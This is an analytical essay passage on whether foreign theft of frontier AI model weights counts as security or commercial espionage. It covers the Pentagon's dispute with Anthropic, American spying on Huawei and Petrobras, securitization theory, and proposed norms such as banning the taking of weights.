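Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label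 on Anthropic*, 2026).

The September ruling lets the Pentagon stop using a product and bar its contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not make Anthropic supply anything. Anthropic openly refused a demand from the military, kept selling Claude to others and won one of its two cases. No Chinese company is publicly known to have done anything similar.

But the refusal was expensive, and the outcome might have been different if the Pentagon had carried out its other threat, to use the Defense Production Act to remove the model's restrictions. Nobody knows whether a court would have allowed that. The dispute was also about the military's terms for using a model it was already paying for. The public would be less likely to notice a secret request for a copy of stolen weights, and a company hiding stolen property would be less eager to sue.

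### A power to demand is not a demand

The main objection to the argument is that a state may never use a power it has. The Chinese state's power to demand a stolen model from a company does not make the company part of the state, nor does it show that the state asked for the model or knew of the theft.

The argument also proves too much, because if applied consistently it would mean that no company in the United States, Britain, France or Germany is private. An American developer that stole a competitor's weights would be spying for Washington, because the government could obtain the weights with a warrant or perhaps a defense order. By Geng's account, companies in Britain, France and Germany would be arms of their states too.

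The argument has even stranger results when applied to citizens. xAI accused Xuechen Li, a Chinese national, of taking its source code when he was about to join OpenAI. If every Chinese citizen's duty to assist the intelligence services were enough to make a theft state espionage, Li's alleged theft would count as spying by Beijing, even though the dispute is between two American companies.

Defenders of the argument can reply that similar laws do not make compulsion equally likely. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) calls the Chinese government's legal and extra-legal ability to compel companies "unique". American companies can challenge demands in independent courts and sometimes win. They can also complain in public about many demands, and journalists, legislators and opposition parties may take up their case. Cory points out that China has no independent judiciary able to review the state's access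 to data. The difference between the countries is real but less clear than this suggests, since Yahoo fought a demand in secret and lost.

These laws mainly affect whether an agency that wants a stolen model gets it, not how often agencies want one. As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese officers ask for one in five of the models that their country's companies steal and always succeed, while American officers ask for the same share but succeed only half the time. The Chinese state would obtain 20 percent of the models its companies steal, and the American state 10 percent. If officers seldom asked, most thefts would remain private even where companies could never refuse.

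Chinese intelligence services might ask for a copy nearly every time a Chinese company steals one of the best models, because a model that can find software flaws is much more useful to them than a process for making white pigment. The state is therefore more likely to obtain stolen frontier AI than most other stolen technology, and a developer deciding how well to guard its weights would be sensible to assume that a copy taken by any Chinese thief could reach the state.

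American courts have accepted precautions based on that kind of risk. In December 2024, an appeals court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Writing for the court, Ginsburg (2024) found the government's security reasons compelling. Congress did not have to wait for Beijing to misuse the app. But a government needs evidence of what another state did before it can fairly accuse that state of a particular theft.

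Even if a government were certain to gain access to a stolen model, that would not establish why the model was stolen. A game studio in Shanghai might steal a model in March so that the characters in its games can hold conversations, and state security officers might take a copy in November. The officers would have acquired the model for security reasons, but the studio would still have stolen it to sell games. If no official knew about the theft in March, no government conducted or supported it, and the norm does not address what the officers did afterwards.

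The date of a demand is therefore better evidence of the state's role in a theft than the legal power to make one. If the officers had come in February and told the studio to steal the model, or promised it protection from the police in return for a copy, the state would have directed or knowingly supported the theft. Investigators would need evidence of that conversation, because Article 14 shows only that the officers could have demanded the studio's help.

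Compelled assistance could matter more in an American criminal case, because section 1831 covers a thief who knows that his theft will benefit a foreign government. An engineer who had seen intelligence officers collect a copy of every model his company stole would know that they would collect the next one. But a general duty to cooperate does not establish that knowledge, because it shows only that the state might benefit.

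The argument also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to classify every Chinese theft as a security matter. Even if the state was the thief, its motive could still be commercial. If the game studio were an arm of the Chinese government, then the government would have stolen a model in March to help a company sell games, which it promised in 2015 not to do.

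## Defense contracts and American practice in spying on companies

Several American AI developers work for the Pentagon, and American agencies have long spied on foreign companies they thought mattered to security. A government accused of stealing a frontier model from one of these developers can argue that if this American practice is legitimate, its own agencies may spy on the Pentagon's AI suppliers too.

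### What AI developers do for the Pentagon

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The head of the office said the military would use the companies' technology in warfighting and intelligence as well as in office work.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of partly redacted documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. It reports that, besides selling software, the companies agreed to build prototypes of military tools, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its war games, and brief officials on how well their models performed and what later ones might do. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions and the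 threats it faced. Some of the briefings would be classified.

The work then moved onto classified networks. A contract amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the combatant commands that run American operations. No published document ties DeepSeek to the Chinese military this closely. On May 1 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had revealed almost nothing about the terms.

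The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that is open to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon is phasing out Anthropic's models because of a dispute with the company over limits on military use. By September 10 the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off the models and expected to finish that month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Until then the military had relied heavily on Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used the company's technology in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

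OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon rules out use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine (2026). A foreign intelligence service would still have good reason to count OpenAI, Google and xAI as military suppliers.

### American spying on foreign companies

The best-documented American operation against a technology company targeted Huawei. The New York Times and Der Spiegel described it in March 2014, using documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, read executives' emails, and copied a list of more than 1,400 customers and the source code of some products. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military and learning how to break into Huawei's equipment, because many of the NSA's targets used it.

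The White House replied that it does not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. None of the published documents contradicts this, and American router makers do not appear to have received Huawei's code. But the operation shows that the United States did not require proof that a company worked for a foreign military before targeting it. The NSA broke into Huawei partly to find out whether it worked for the Chinese army.

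Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, is a harder case for the American distinction. In September 2013, the Brazilian broadcaster Globo showed slides from an NSA training presentation that named the company as a target. The slides did not show what the agency wanted or took. Brazil was about to auction rights to a huge offshore oil field, and President Dilma Rousseff said that if the report was true, the motive was economic and strategic rather than security. She called off a state visit to Washington.

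James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, responded on the day of the broadcast by denying that American agencies steal trade secrets for American companies. In the same statement he defended collecting economic intelligence, which he said could give early warning of financial crises and insight into other countries' economic policies. Spying on a state-controlled oil company would fit those purposes, and so would obtaining its plans for an auction in which American companies might bid. Outsiders had only Clapper's word that no bidder would see those plans.

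Petrobras's president told the Brazilian Senate that most of the data the NSA had collected was public. But the law professor Orly Lobel warned in *America's hypocritical approach to economic espionage* (2013) that the affair would damage the American campaign for tougher trade secret laws abroad, because other countries had begun to see the United States as the predator.

Former CIA director James Woolsey responded to a European outcry over American eavesdropping in The Wall Street Journal in March 2000, writing, "we have spied on you because you bribe". He argued that European companies paid bribes to win contracts for products that were often more expensive or less advanced than American ones. When American agencies caught a company doing this, he wrote, they did not tell its American competitors. American officials instead complained to the government taking the bribes, which often then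 gave at least part of the contract to the best bidder, sometimes an American company.

American companies could therefore profit from spying without receiving a secret. In 1994, for example, Raytheon won a contract worth more than $1 billion for a surveillance system in the Amazon, reportedly after American intelligence had caught its French competitor offering bribes. Woolsey would say that the purpose was to stop corruption and that Raytheon's gain was a side effect. Under a knowledge test, though, this operation looks commercial, since officials must have known which company was likely to win the contract instead. The United States could hardly support that test without giving up a practice it defends.

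American agencies have also helped whole industries by spying on trade talks. Ross Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, writes that the CIA and the NSA listened in on Japan's delegation during car trade talks in the 1990s and passed what they learned to American negotiators. The agencies were spying on a government, but Detroit's carmakers stood to gain from a better deal.

### Spying on the United States that officials accepted

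In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background records on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human resources agency. The files contained fingerprints and the personal histories that people provide to get a security clearance. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

Some of the country's most senior intelligence figures refused to call China's theft of the records illegitimate. Clapper said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, called the records a legitimate target and said the United States should be ashamed of failing to protect them. This view was common among intelligence officials, but many politicians rejected it. Senator John McCain was appalled when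 Clapper told a Senate hearing that people in glass houses should be careful about throwing stones.

OPM is a government agency, so these remarks do not directly settle what a foreign service may take from a company. But the hackers got in with a login from KeyPoint, a private contractor that carried out background checks, and neither man suggested that going through a business made the operation improper.

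The Justice Department described a limit five years later, in February 2020, when it charged four members of the Chinese military with hacking Equifax, a credit bureau, and taking personal data on nearly half of all Americans. Attorney General William Barr said the United States does not normally prosecute foreign soldiers and spies for traditional intelligence work, but he made an exception for the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data. The charges also included theft of trade secrets. An AI developer holds its users' conversations, which can be at least as personal as their credit records. On Barr's view, a foreign intelligence service that copied all those conversations along with a model could not use the developer's Pentagon contract to excuse the theft.

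### China's accusations against American agencies

China says that American agencies also target its technology companies. In September 2023, its state security ministry accused the United States of breaking into Huawei's servers since 2009, an accusation that matches the leaked documents. In December 2024, CNCERT, China's national center for responding to cyberattacks, said that a suspected American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from a research institute for advanced materials and from a large company in smart energy and digital technology. In April 2025, it made the same accusation about a supplier of commercial encryption.

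The Chinese evidence for the newer cases is thin. In its fuller reports on the first two, CNCERT noted that the intruders worked mainly during daytime hours on US Eastern Time, Monday to Friday, and took American holidays off. Such patterns can suggest a country, but other countries share the time zone, and a careful hacker can fake a work schedule. CNCERT did not identify the agency it suspected.

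Even if the accusations are true, they do not show that the United States broke its word. An intelligence service would want to know how a Chinese encryption product works, and advanced materials go into aircraft and missiles as well as consumer goods. CNCERT published no evidence that an American company received anything. Without a recipient or some other sign of commercial intent, the thefts look more like the Huawei operation than the commercial theft that the two governments renounced in 2015.

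### The American rule applied to American developers

If DeepSeek had a contract to put its engineers in a Chinese military headquarters, give officers advance notice of its next models, and run its software on their classified networks, American intelligence agencies would try to read its files. Few people in Washington would object. PPD-28 allowed such spying for national security purposes, and the order that replaced its trade secret clause still does. By the same rule, a Chinese intelligence service may spy on OpenAI to learn about the American military.

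A defense contract does not make OpenAI a legitimate target for every purpose. Boeing builds fighter jets, but a foreign government that stole Boeing's airliner designs to help its own country's planemaker would still be committing commercial espionage. A defense contract gives a foreign government a believable security reason for spying on the supplier, but it does not prove that the government acted for that reason.

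Accepting that a company is a permitted target also does not prevent anyone from defending it. Countries routinely catch and imprison foreign spies for things their own spies do. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as its most important proposal. The United States could adopt such a strategy without claiming that every such theft breaks the norm.

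#### Whether one contract exposes the whole company

On a narrow view, a defense contract exposes to spying only the models that a company supplies and the people who work on them. This view is appealing because the Pentagon buys from a very large number of American businesses. Amazon's cloud division is one of the eight companies on the May list, but that does not make Amazon's book sales a military matter.

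AI developers are harder to divide into military and commercial parts. Under the 2025 contracts, they tell the Pentagon about future models and forecast the models' risks, so a foreign intelligence service that wants to know what American forces will have next year would look in a developer's unreleased research. The same researchers and training methods probably also serve the consumer products. It would be reasonable to count that research as something a foreign military has a reason to spy on, but not the developer's advertising plans, its prices for business customers or the products that American forces do not use.

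American practice gives little support to even this moderate limit. The NSA copied Huawei's customer list and read its chief executive's email before anyone had established that the company worked for the Chinese army. If a foreign service searched all of OpenAI's systems to see what it did for the Pentagon, the United States could complain about the intrusion, but it would be inconsistent to complain that the search was too broad.

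#### Whether the public uses the same model

Developers could try to separate their military and civilian models. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes ChatGPT Mil as a version for the armed forces. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it runs on a government cloud and that OpenAI does not use the military's data to train its public models. For classified work, OpenAI runs its own safety systems and does not supply models with the "guardrails off", according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

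None of this shows that the underlying weights differ, because a custom version may be the public model with different settings and a more secure server. One of the clearest known differences is that the military's version can do less. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

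The military might also want its models to refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" among the contract papers. The Pentagon and OpenAI replied that this was draft material and not in the final contract.

If the public and military models have the same weights, someone who steals the public model also steals the military one. That makes the security motive more believable, but it also makes some thefts less necessary, because a foreign analyst with a subscription can learn a good deal about the military model by testing the public one. An intelligence service that steals the weights anyway must want something that a customer cannot get. It may want to remove the safeguards, search for hidden weaknesses or run the model itself.

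If the military and public versions of the model have different weights, the version the thief takes is a clue to the purpose of the theft, though a thief might take the public version only because the military one was better guarded.

### Learning about a model and taking it to use

A developer's contract with the Pentagon gives a foreign service more reason to find out what American forces can do than to acquire the same abilities. A model from a developer with no military customers would serve a foreign army just as well, so the contract is a much weaker reason for acquiring them. The table separates four things a foreign service might do.

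| What the service does | What it wants | How much the defense contract matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reads test results and messages between the developer and the Pentagon | To know what American forces can do with the model | A great deal |
| Copies the weights and searches them for flaws | To deceive or disable a system that American forces use | A great deal, but only for models they use |
| Copies the weights and runs them for its own analysts | A better tool for its own work | Very little |
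| Copies the weights and gives them to a company | A stronger competitor in the market | Not at all |

The second row shows that someone can copy a model to learn about it. The NSA took Huawei's source code for a similar reason: it wanted to get into other people's routers, not make its own. A foreign military that held a copy of the Pentagon's model could test in private which inputs mislead it or make it stop working. American officials also worry about such a failure. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that when the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September, the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down and ruin an operation.

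The theft in the third row is still security espionage under the 2015 norm, since an intelligence service may steal tools for its own use. It qualifies because the model is useful to the thief, and the victim's contracts add almost nothing to that usefulness. For example, once the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's Claude, a foreign service has less reason to search it for flaws that might affect American forces, but just as much reason to run it for its own analysts.

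An intelligence service that copied a model to look for flaws might later give it to a state-backed company, even if nobody had planned that at the time of the theft. Copied weights lend themselves to this later commercial use much more than a test report does, because the company could run the model in its own business, for example to handle customer service.

### Fabre and Bellaby on whom states may spy on

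A kind of spying can be wrong even if states accept it. In her 2022 book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre defends some economic espionage as self-defense. Bellaby, who studies the ethics of intelligence at the University of Sheffield, thinks she permits too much.

Fabre holds that companies have a right to keep their information secret, but that they can lose this right, or others can override it, when people's fundamental rights are under threat. In one of her examples, a country called Blue is fighting an unjust war against Green. One corporation supplies Blue's forces with weapons and another supplies them with computer systems. If Green is losing, Fabre thinks its leaders are permitted to spy on both corporations to undermine them. Today's AI developers resemble the supplier of computer systems, so on Fabre's view a military contract can make an AI developer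 a legitimate target for spying.

But Fabre's permission is narrower than the American rule, because it depends on who is in the right. Green may spy on Blue's suppliers because Blue is the aggressor, but Blue may not spy on Green's. The American rule is the same for every spy service, so Clapper could salute the OPM hackers without asking whose cause was just. A foreign government that relied on Fabre to justify stealing a model from a Pentagon supplier would first have to show that it was defending people against a serious threat, and the supplier's contract alone would not show that.

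In a second example, a company with close ties to a hostile state maintains Green's nuclear reactors, and Green spies on the company to make sure the reactors are safe. Bellaby largely accepts this because the spying only informs Green's leaders about a danger to their own people, and the company loses only some privacy. A government could make much the same argument if its hospitals ran on a foreign AI model and it secretly read the developer's security reports.

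Bellaby objects when a state uses what it learns to gain at someone else's expense. He imagines two states, Blue and Red, that buy oil from the same company, which has a fixed supply. Blue steals information that lets it force down the price and take a larger share, and Red's citizens suffer although they have done nothing to deserve it. He argues that their loss is more than a side effect because Blue gets its extra oil by taking it from them.

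Unlike oil, a model stays with its owner when it is stolen, so both countries can use it at once. If a foreign intelligence service runs a copy on its own computers, the developer may not lose any customers. If the service gives the copy to a competitor, the two companies compete for the same buyers, and Bellaby's argument applies in full. Workers lose jobs, investors lose savings, and the businesses that depend on them suffer. He accepts that markets hurt people all the time, but distinguishes letting that happen from causing it by theft. In his view, a government may subsidize its own companies but may not sabotage their competitors.

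One of Bellaby's own examples shows that security espionage can hurt a company's employees as much as commercial espionage does. He cites a Chinese state-backed hack of the American company EMC, which led to the loss of 700 jobs and more than $1 billion in stock value. This looks like security espionage, because the stolen data concerned products that protected other organizations' networks, and intruders soon used it against the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Bellaby's concern for bystanders is therefore a reason for restraint in both kinds of spying, although it weighs more heavily against the commercial kind, which aims to beat the victim in the market.

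Both writers also ask which individuals a state may target. According to Bellaby, people can give up their normal protection by taking on a particular role, or forfeit it by becoming a threat to others. An OpenAI engineer who volunteers to help officers at a combatant command has plausibly done one or the other. A colleague who improves the chatbot's Portuguese has not, and neither have the millions of people whose conversations are stored on the company's servers. An intelligence service could therefore have a fair case for reading the engineer's messages to the Pentagon but none for copying everyone else's, even if they are all on the same network.

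## What the norm loses when frontier AI is called a security asset

A Pentagon contract gives foreign spies a reason to study the developer that signed it. When American officials call frontier models in general a national security asset, they give those spies a broader reason, because whatever is vital to one country's security is probably also useful to its rivals' security.

Calling frontier AI a security asset helps a government protect its models by justifying counterintelligence work at the labs, vetting of engineers, sanctions on thieves and export controls. But it makes a later complaint about commercial espionage harder to sustain, because Beijing could quote American documents to show that any government would want a stolen model for its security. It could also quote outside experts such as CNAS, which argued in June 2026 that the United States cannot let its progress in AI "enable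 China's national security apparatus".

Such quotations would give a thief a believable excuse for taking a model, though they would not prove why the thief took it. The excuse is useful because other governments seldom see the files that would prove the motive.

### How officials turn an issue into a security matter

Political scientists call this kind of labeling securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They studied how leaders persuade people to treat an issue as a matter of survival, rather than which dangers really threaten a country.

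In Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitization begins when a "securitizing actor", usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for emergency measures outside the normal rules. The threatened thing, or "referent object", can be a state, an industry or an animal species. If the relevant audience, such as voters or other politicians, accepts both the threat and the measures, the actor has securitized the issue. Otherwise the declaration remains only a "securitizing move".

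A threat can be real and still go through this process. The theory focuses on what leaders gain by using the word "security". In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that they claim "a special right to use whatever means are necessary", which elites can easily exploit for their own ends. He did not think more security was always better, and wrote that conditions in Eastern Europe during the Cold War could improve only through "less security, more politics".

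Parts of American AI policy fit the theory well. The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline was an exceptional measure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defense research institute RUSI, suggested that the letter might be the "tip of the spear" in securitizing the industry. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the executive order from earlier that month relies on developers' cooperation.

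AI companies use security language too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds it throughout their submissions to the government on the AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets and technological dynamism best served the country's economic and security interests. The paper warns that such language turns policy questions with several reasonable answers into matters of national survival.

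According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the Chinese state treats threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development. A Chinese official who thinks this way could regard stealing a model to help the economy as a security measure, which makes the American distinction between security and commercial espionage harder to apply.

The theory is mainly about how leaders persuade an audience at home, but rivals abroad hear the same claims. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more catastrophic Americans say frontier AI could be, the more reason China has to see American labs as part of a national security project. It predicts that both governments will form closer ties with their labs in response. Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma. One state's precautions look threatening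 to another, which takes its own precautions, and both end up less safe.

### What each label changes in practice

Harrell (2018), a former State Department sanctions official, told a Senate committee that the United States usually tries to deter and punish China for stealing companies' secrets and passing them to Chinese firms, but regards Chinese spying on the American government as normal statecraft, to be met with stronger defenses and traditional tools. By that standard, calling the theft of a model a security matter should make the American response to the thief's government milder.

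| | If officials call the theft commercial | If officials call it security espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The FBI, while the victim may also sue | The FBI, probably with more help from intelligence agencies |
| Penalties for a captured thief | Up to 10 years, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government | The same, or up to life if the thief gave classified defense secrets to a foreign government |
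| Usual response to a foreign government | Public accusations, indictments and economic pressure | Better defenses and traditional counterintelligence |
| Retaliation in kind | Stealing for American companies, which American rules forbid for signals intelligence | Spying in return, which states accept |

Calling frontier AI a security asset affects who investigates its theft less than one might expect. As Dreyfuss and Lobel describe, the FBI's counterintelligence staff worked on trade secrets long before frontier AI. They produced *The Company Man*, a film in which a Chinese company tries to buy an American engineer's knowledge of insulation, and the bureau showed it at more than 1,300 industry briefings.

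Prison terms depend mostly on whom the thief meant to benefit, so calling a model a security asset does not lengthen them unless the government also classifies it. Sanctions don't require the label, because the 2022 law on trade secret theft also covers threats to the country's economic health. Export controls and security clearances are harder to justify without the label.

Officials can also call a theft a security threat without calling what was stolen a security asset. Obama did this in his sanctions order of April 2015, and he did not have to argue that the stolen secrets were useful to an army. Just Security recommends using existing legal powers against Chinese distillers in stages, with harsher measures if the copying continues. The government could justify many of those measures by the damage to American companies, which would leave Beijing fewer American security claims to quote.

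Calling a frontier model a security asset rather than a commercial one matters most for retaliation. If China steals an American model for its spies, few governments would object to American spies stealing a Chinese one. If China steals it for a company, the equivalent response would be to steal for an American company, and the United States would be doing what it had just condemned. Some business leaders and officials have wanted to let companies hack back. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Responding to State-Sponsored Theft of Intellectual Property* advises against this because of legal and practical difficulties, and instead recommends measures against the commercial interests that motivate much of the theft.

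### The comparison with hospitals and power grids

The United States could call frontier models vital to its security and still condemn their theft as wrongful. Officials describe hospitals and power grids as essential to the nation, and that does not make it acceptable for foreign hackers to shut them down.

The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses* takes this approach. It recommends that Australia make AI-enabled economic espionage a national security priority and cover AI supply chains in its critical infrastructure rules. It also recommends that governments respond together when a state breaks the G20 norm, and insist that AI "does not create a grey-zone exemption".

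Like AI models, power grids serve both homes and military bases, yet governments still condemn peacetime attacks on them. This suggests that calling a model a security asset does not make stealing it acceptable.

But governments condemn the damage in these cases. Copying a power grid's wiring plans doesn't interrupt the electricity supply, and intelligence services regard such plans as legitimate targets. The comparison therefore supports a rule against deleting a developer's weights or corrupting its training data more than it supports a rule against copying a model.

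Hospitals also get special protection because of their civilian work, and in wartime they can lose it if fighters use them to attack the enemy. Officials usually call a hospital vital because it treats patients, but they often have soldiers and spies in mind when they call a model a security asset. A government that wanted to rely on the comparison would do better to stress the businesses and public services that depend on the model.

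### Guarding labs like weapons facilities

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts that frontier AI is a security asset and would rely on protecting it. In his 2025 War on the Rocks article, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, he compares labs working toward advanced general AI to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". He doubts that companies can defend themselves against a determined state. According to a Gladstone AI report he cites, an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center.

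Arnold proposes sorting models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them for safety and disclose information about them, while the state enforced secrecy around sensitive assets such as weights. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centers, vet the staff, and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

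This plan doesn't require a purpose test. A guard can stop a thief in the same way whether the thief works for a carmaker or an army, and if the theft fails, governments have no stolen model to argue about. But Arnold acknowledges that secure data centers take years to build, while leading models improve in months. If a foreign service stole a high-risk model in the meantime, the United States would have trouble presenting the theft of an official state secret as mainly commercial.

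The comparison with weapons facilities also obscures how hard it is to tell what a thief wanted. A state that steals a warhead design presumably wants to build a warhead, but it may steal a model for ordinary commercial use, such as running a call center. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. Arnold's tiers would at least limit state-secret status to the most dangerous models, though these are likely to include the models foreign companies most want.

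### A norm that may already be dead

Abandoning the norm would do no harm if it had never restrained anyone. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argued in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that the norm "simply does not exist", because massive theft had continued with little penalty. Several thefts described in American indictments took place after Xi made his promise. The United States also had sanctions ready from April 2015, but by the end of 2018 it had not used them against China for commercial hacking. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had reportedly blocked one plan to do so because he feared it would upset trade talks.

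One of their examples is weak. They count part of the hack of the hotel chain Marriott as commercial theft, but the passport numbers the hackers took would be more useful to a spy agency than to a competing hotel. Their general point is more convincing, since a promise that can be broken without penalty is unlikely to stop a government with much to gain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Old Threat* also described Chinese commercial hacking as returning in 2018, but called for a multinational coalition to counter it.

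Even if the norm has failed to restrain China, the American rule still restricts American agencies. Baker (2025), in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, would loosen that rule. He considers the norm dead and points out that even allies are not committed to it. France and Israel are often accused of spying for their companies, and British law makes the country's economic well-being a legitimate aim of intelligence work. He overstates the case when he says that only the United States has sworn off commercial espionage, since he himself describes the G20's pledge.

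Baker would start with industries that China has targeted for national security reasons. Companies that wanted stolen secrets would have to get security clearances, improve their cybersecurity, accept limits on foreign investors and show that they could win in the market. He expects the first customers to be defense contractors and perhaps some makers of dual-use technology. Leading American AI developers would be obvious candidates, so an agency might steal a Chinese lab's training methods and give them to OpenAI.

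Baker acknowledges that companies would lobby for secrets and that spies would learn what those secrets were worth. He suspects that Chinese generals ended up selling stolen designs to the highest bidder. Spies often don't know which secrets matter, so they would also need constant guidance from the companies. Before the first American war with Iraq, intelligence agencies produced a great deal of material on the country but could not tell a tank commander how deep the sand was.

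Baker's plan replaces the purpose test with a list of favored industries. Officials could openly steal to help American companies in those industries win customers, while the old ban and its purpose test would presumably still apply to other industries.

The plan would also give China a defense. If AI's importance to American security justifies stealing for OpenAI, Beijing can argue that its own security justifies stealing for DeepSeek. Baker replies that the norm is worth less to the United States each year as other countries catch up. That may be true across technology as a whole, but American developers still have the strongest models and therefore the most to lose from theft. No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can say how much the norm protects them.

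### Keeping trade secrets apart from national security

Dreyfuss and Lobel would resist the security label for most business secrets. They trace the confusion between economic and national security to at least 2000, when an FBI counterintelligence official told Congress that "national security equals economic security". By 2011, an official report on economic espionage was listing health care and farming technology among foreign spies' targets, and it described the technology's commercial value rather than any military use.

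Critics fear that treating trade secrets as security matters will slow innovation. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed term, so others can build on it only if it leaks or they work it out themselves. Much of the knowledge in trade secrets spreads when engineers change jobs and researchers talk to each other. The argument applies well to frontier AI, where developers hire from each other and employ many foreigners.

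Their remedy would help less with AI. They suggest that prosecutors might reserve criminal charges for the strongest national interests, and they distinguish military or dual-use secrets from those such as a bank's trading software. Since a frontier model is dual-use, stealing one would probably remain a crime on security grounds.

Chander complains more broadly that governments now regulate digital commerce "according to the rules of war". He argues that restrictions on foreign ownership and data flows reduce competition, invite retaliation and give officials more control over companies, while doing little to stop spies. Russian hackers reached American agencies through software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company that Russia did not own. Saudi Arabia obtained information about dissidents from a Twitter employee.

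An export license requirement for weights has the same weakness, since it can block a legal transfer but not a theft. Chander's criticism is less persuasive against staff vetting and network security, which address the ways spies get in. A government could therefore drop some of the measures that come with the security label and keep the most useful ones.

Anyone who holds that officials may not settle the matter by calling AI a security technology still needs the purpose test, because officials then have to find out why a government stole the model.

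### Two narrower rules

Governments could also narrow the norm, perhaps by protecting commercial products and leaving unreleased and military models open to spying. Some people already think about the risks this way. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* singles out unreleased models, but the harm it describes from distilled copies is that Chinese competitors could charge much lower prices and take market share from American companies.

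Since an unreleased model is often next year's product, this rule would leave a developer's most valuable commercial secret unprotected. A state that wanted a model for its companies would steal it shortly before launch. The rule would also need a purpose test for released products, because armies want to search their rivals' commercial software for flaws, as the NSA did with Huawei's source code, and governments are unlikely to give that up.

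Alternatively, governments could ban taking unpublished weights for any purpose and by any method, including through an insider. Spies could still read a developer's test results and its messages to the Pentagon, so a government could learn what a rival's army could do, but it could not take the model and run it. Investigators would have to prove who took the weights but not why, and an unmodified copy on a government's computers would be strong evidence. Distillation and the theft of training methods would remain under the existing norm, which depends on purpose.

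Of these proposals, only a ban on taking weights would remove the trade-off for the stolen model itself. A security purpose would no longer be a defense, so American officials could call a model vital to national security without giving Beijing an excuse for taking it.

It would be difficult to get other countries to agree to a ban on taking model weights. Baker says the American lead in technology gives the United States a good reason to promote the existing norm and other countries a good reason to refuse it. A ban on taking weights would be even more one-sided, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models and would have less to protect. Intelligence services would also be unable to test a stolen copy for weaknesses.

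China would probably want something in return for accepting a ban on taking model weights. According to The Cairo Review, OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested an international body for AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China. Beijing might accept the ban in exchange for a real say in such a body.
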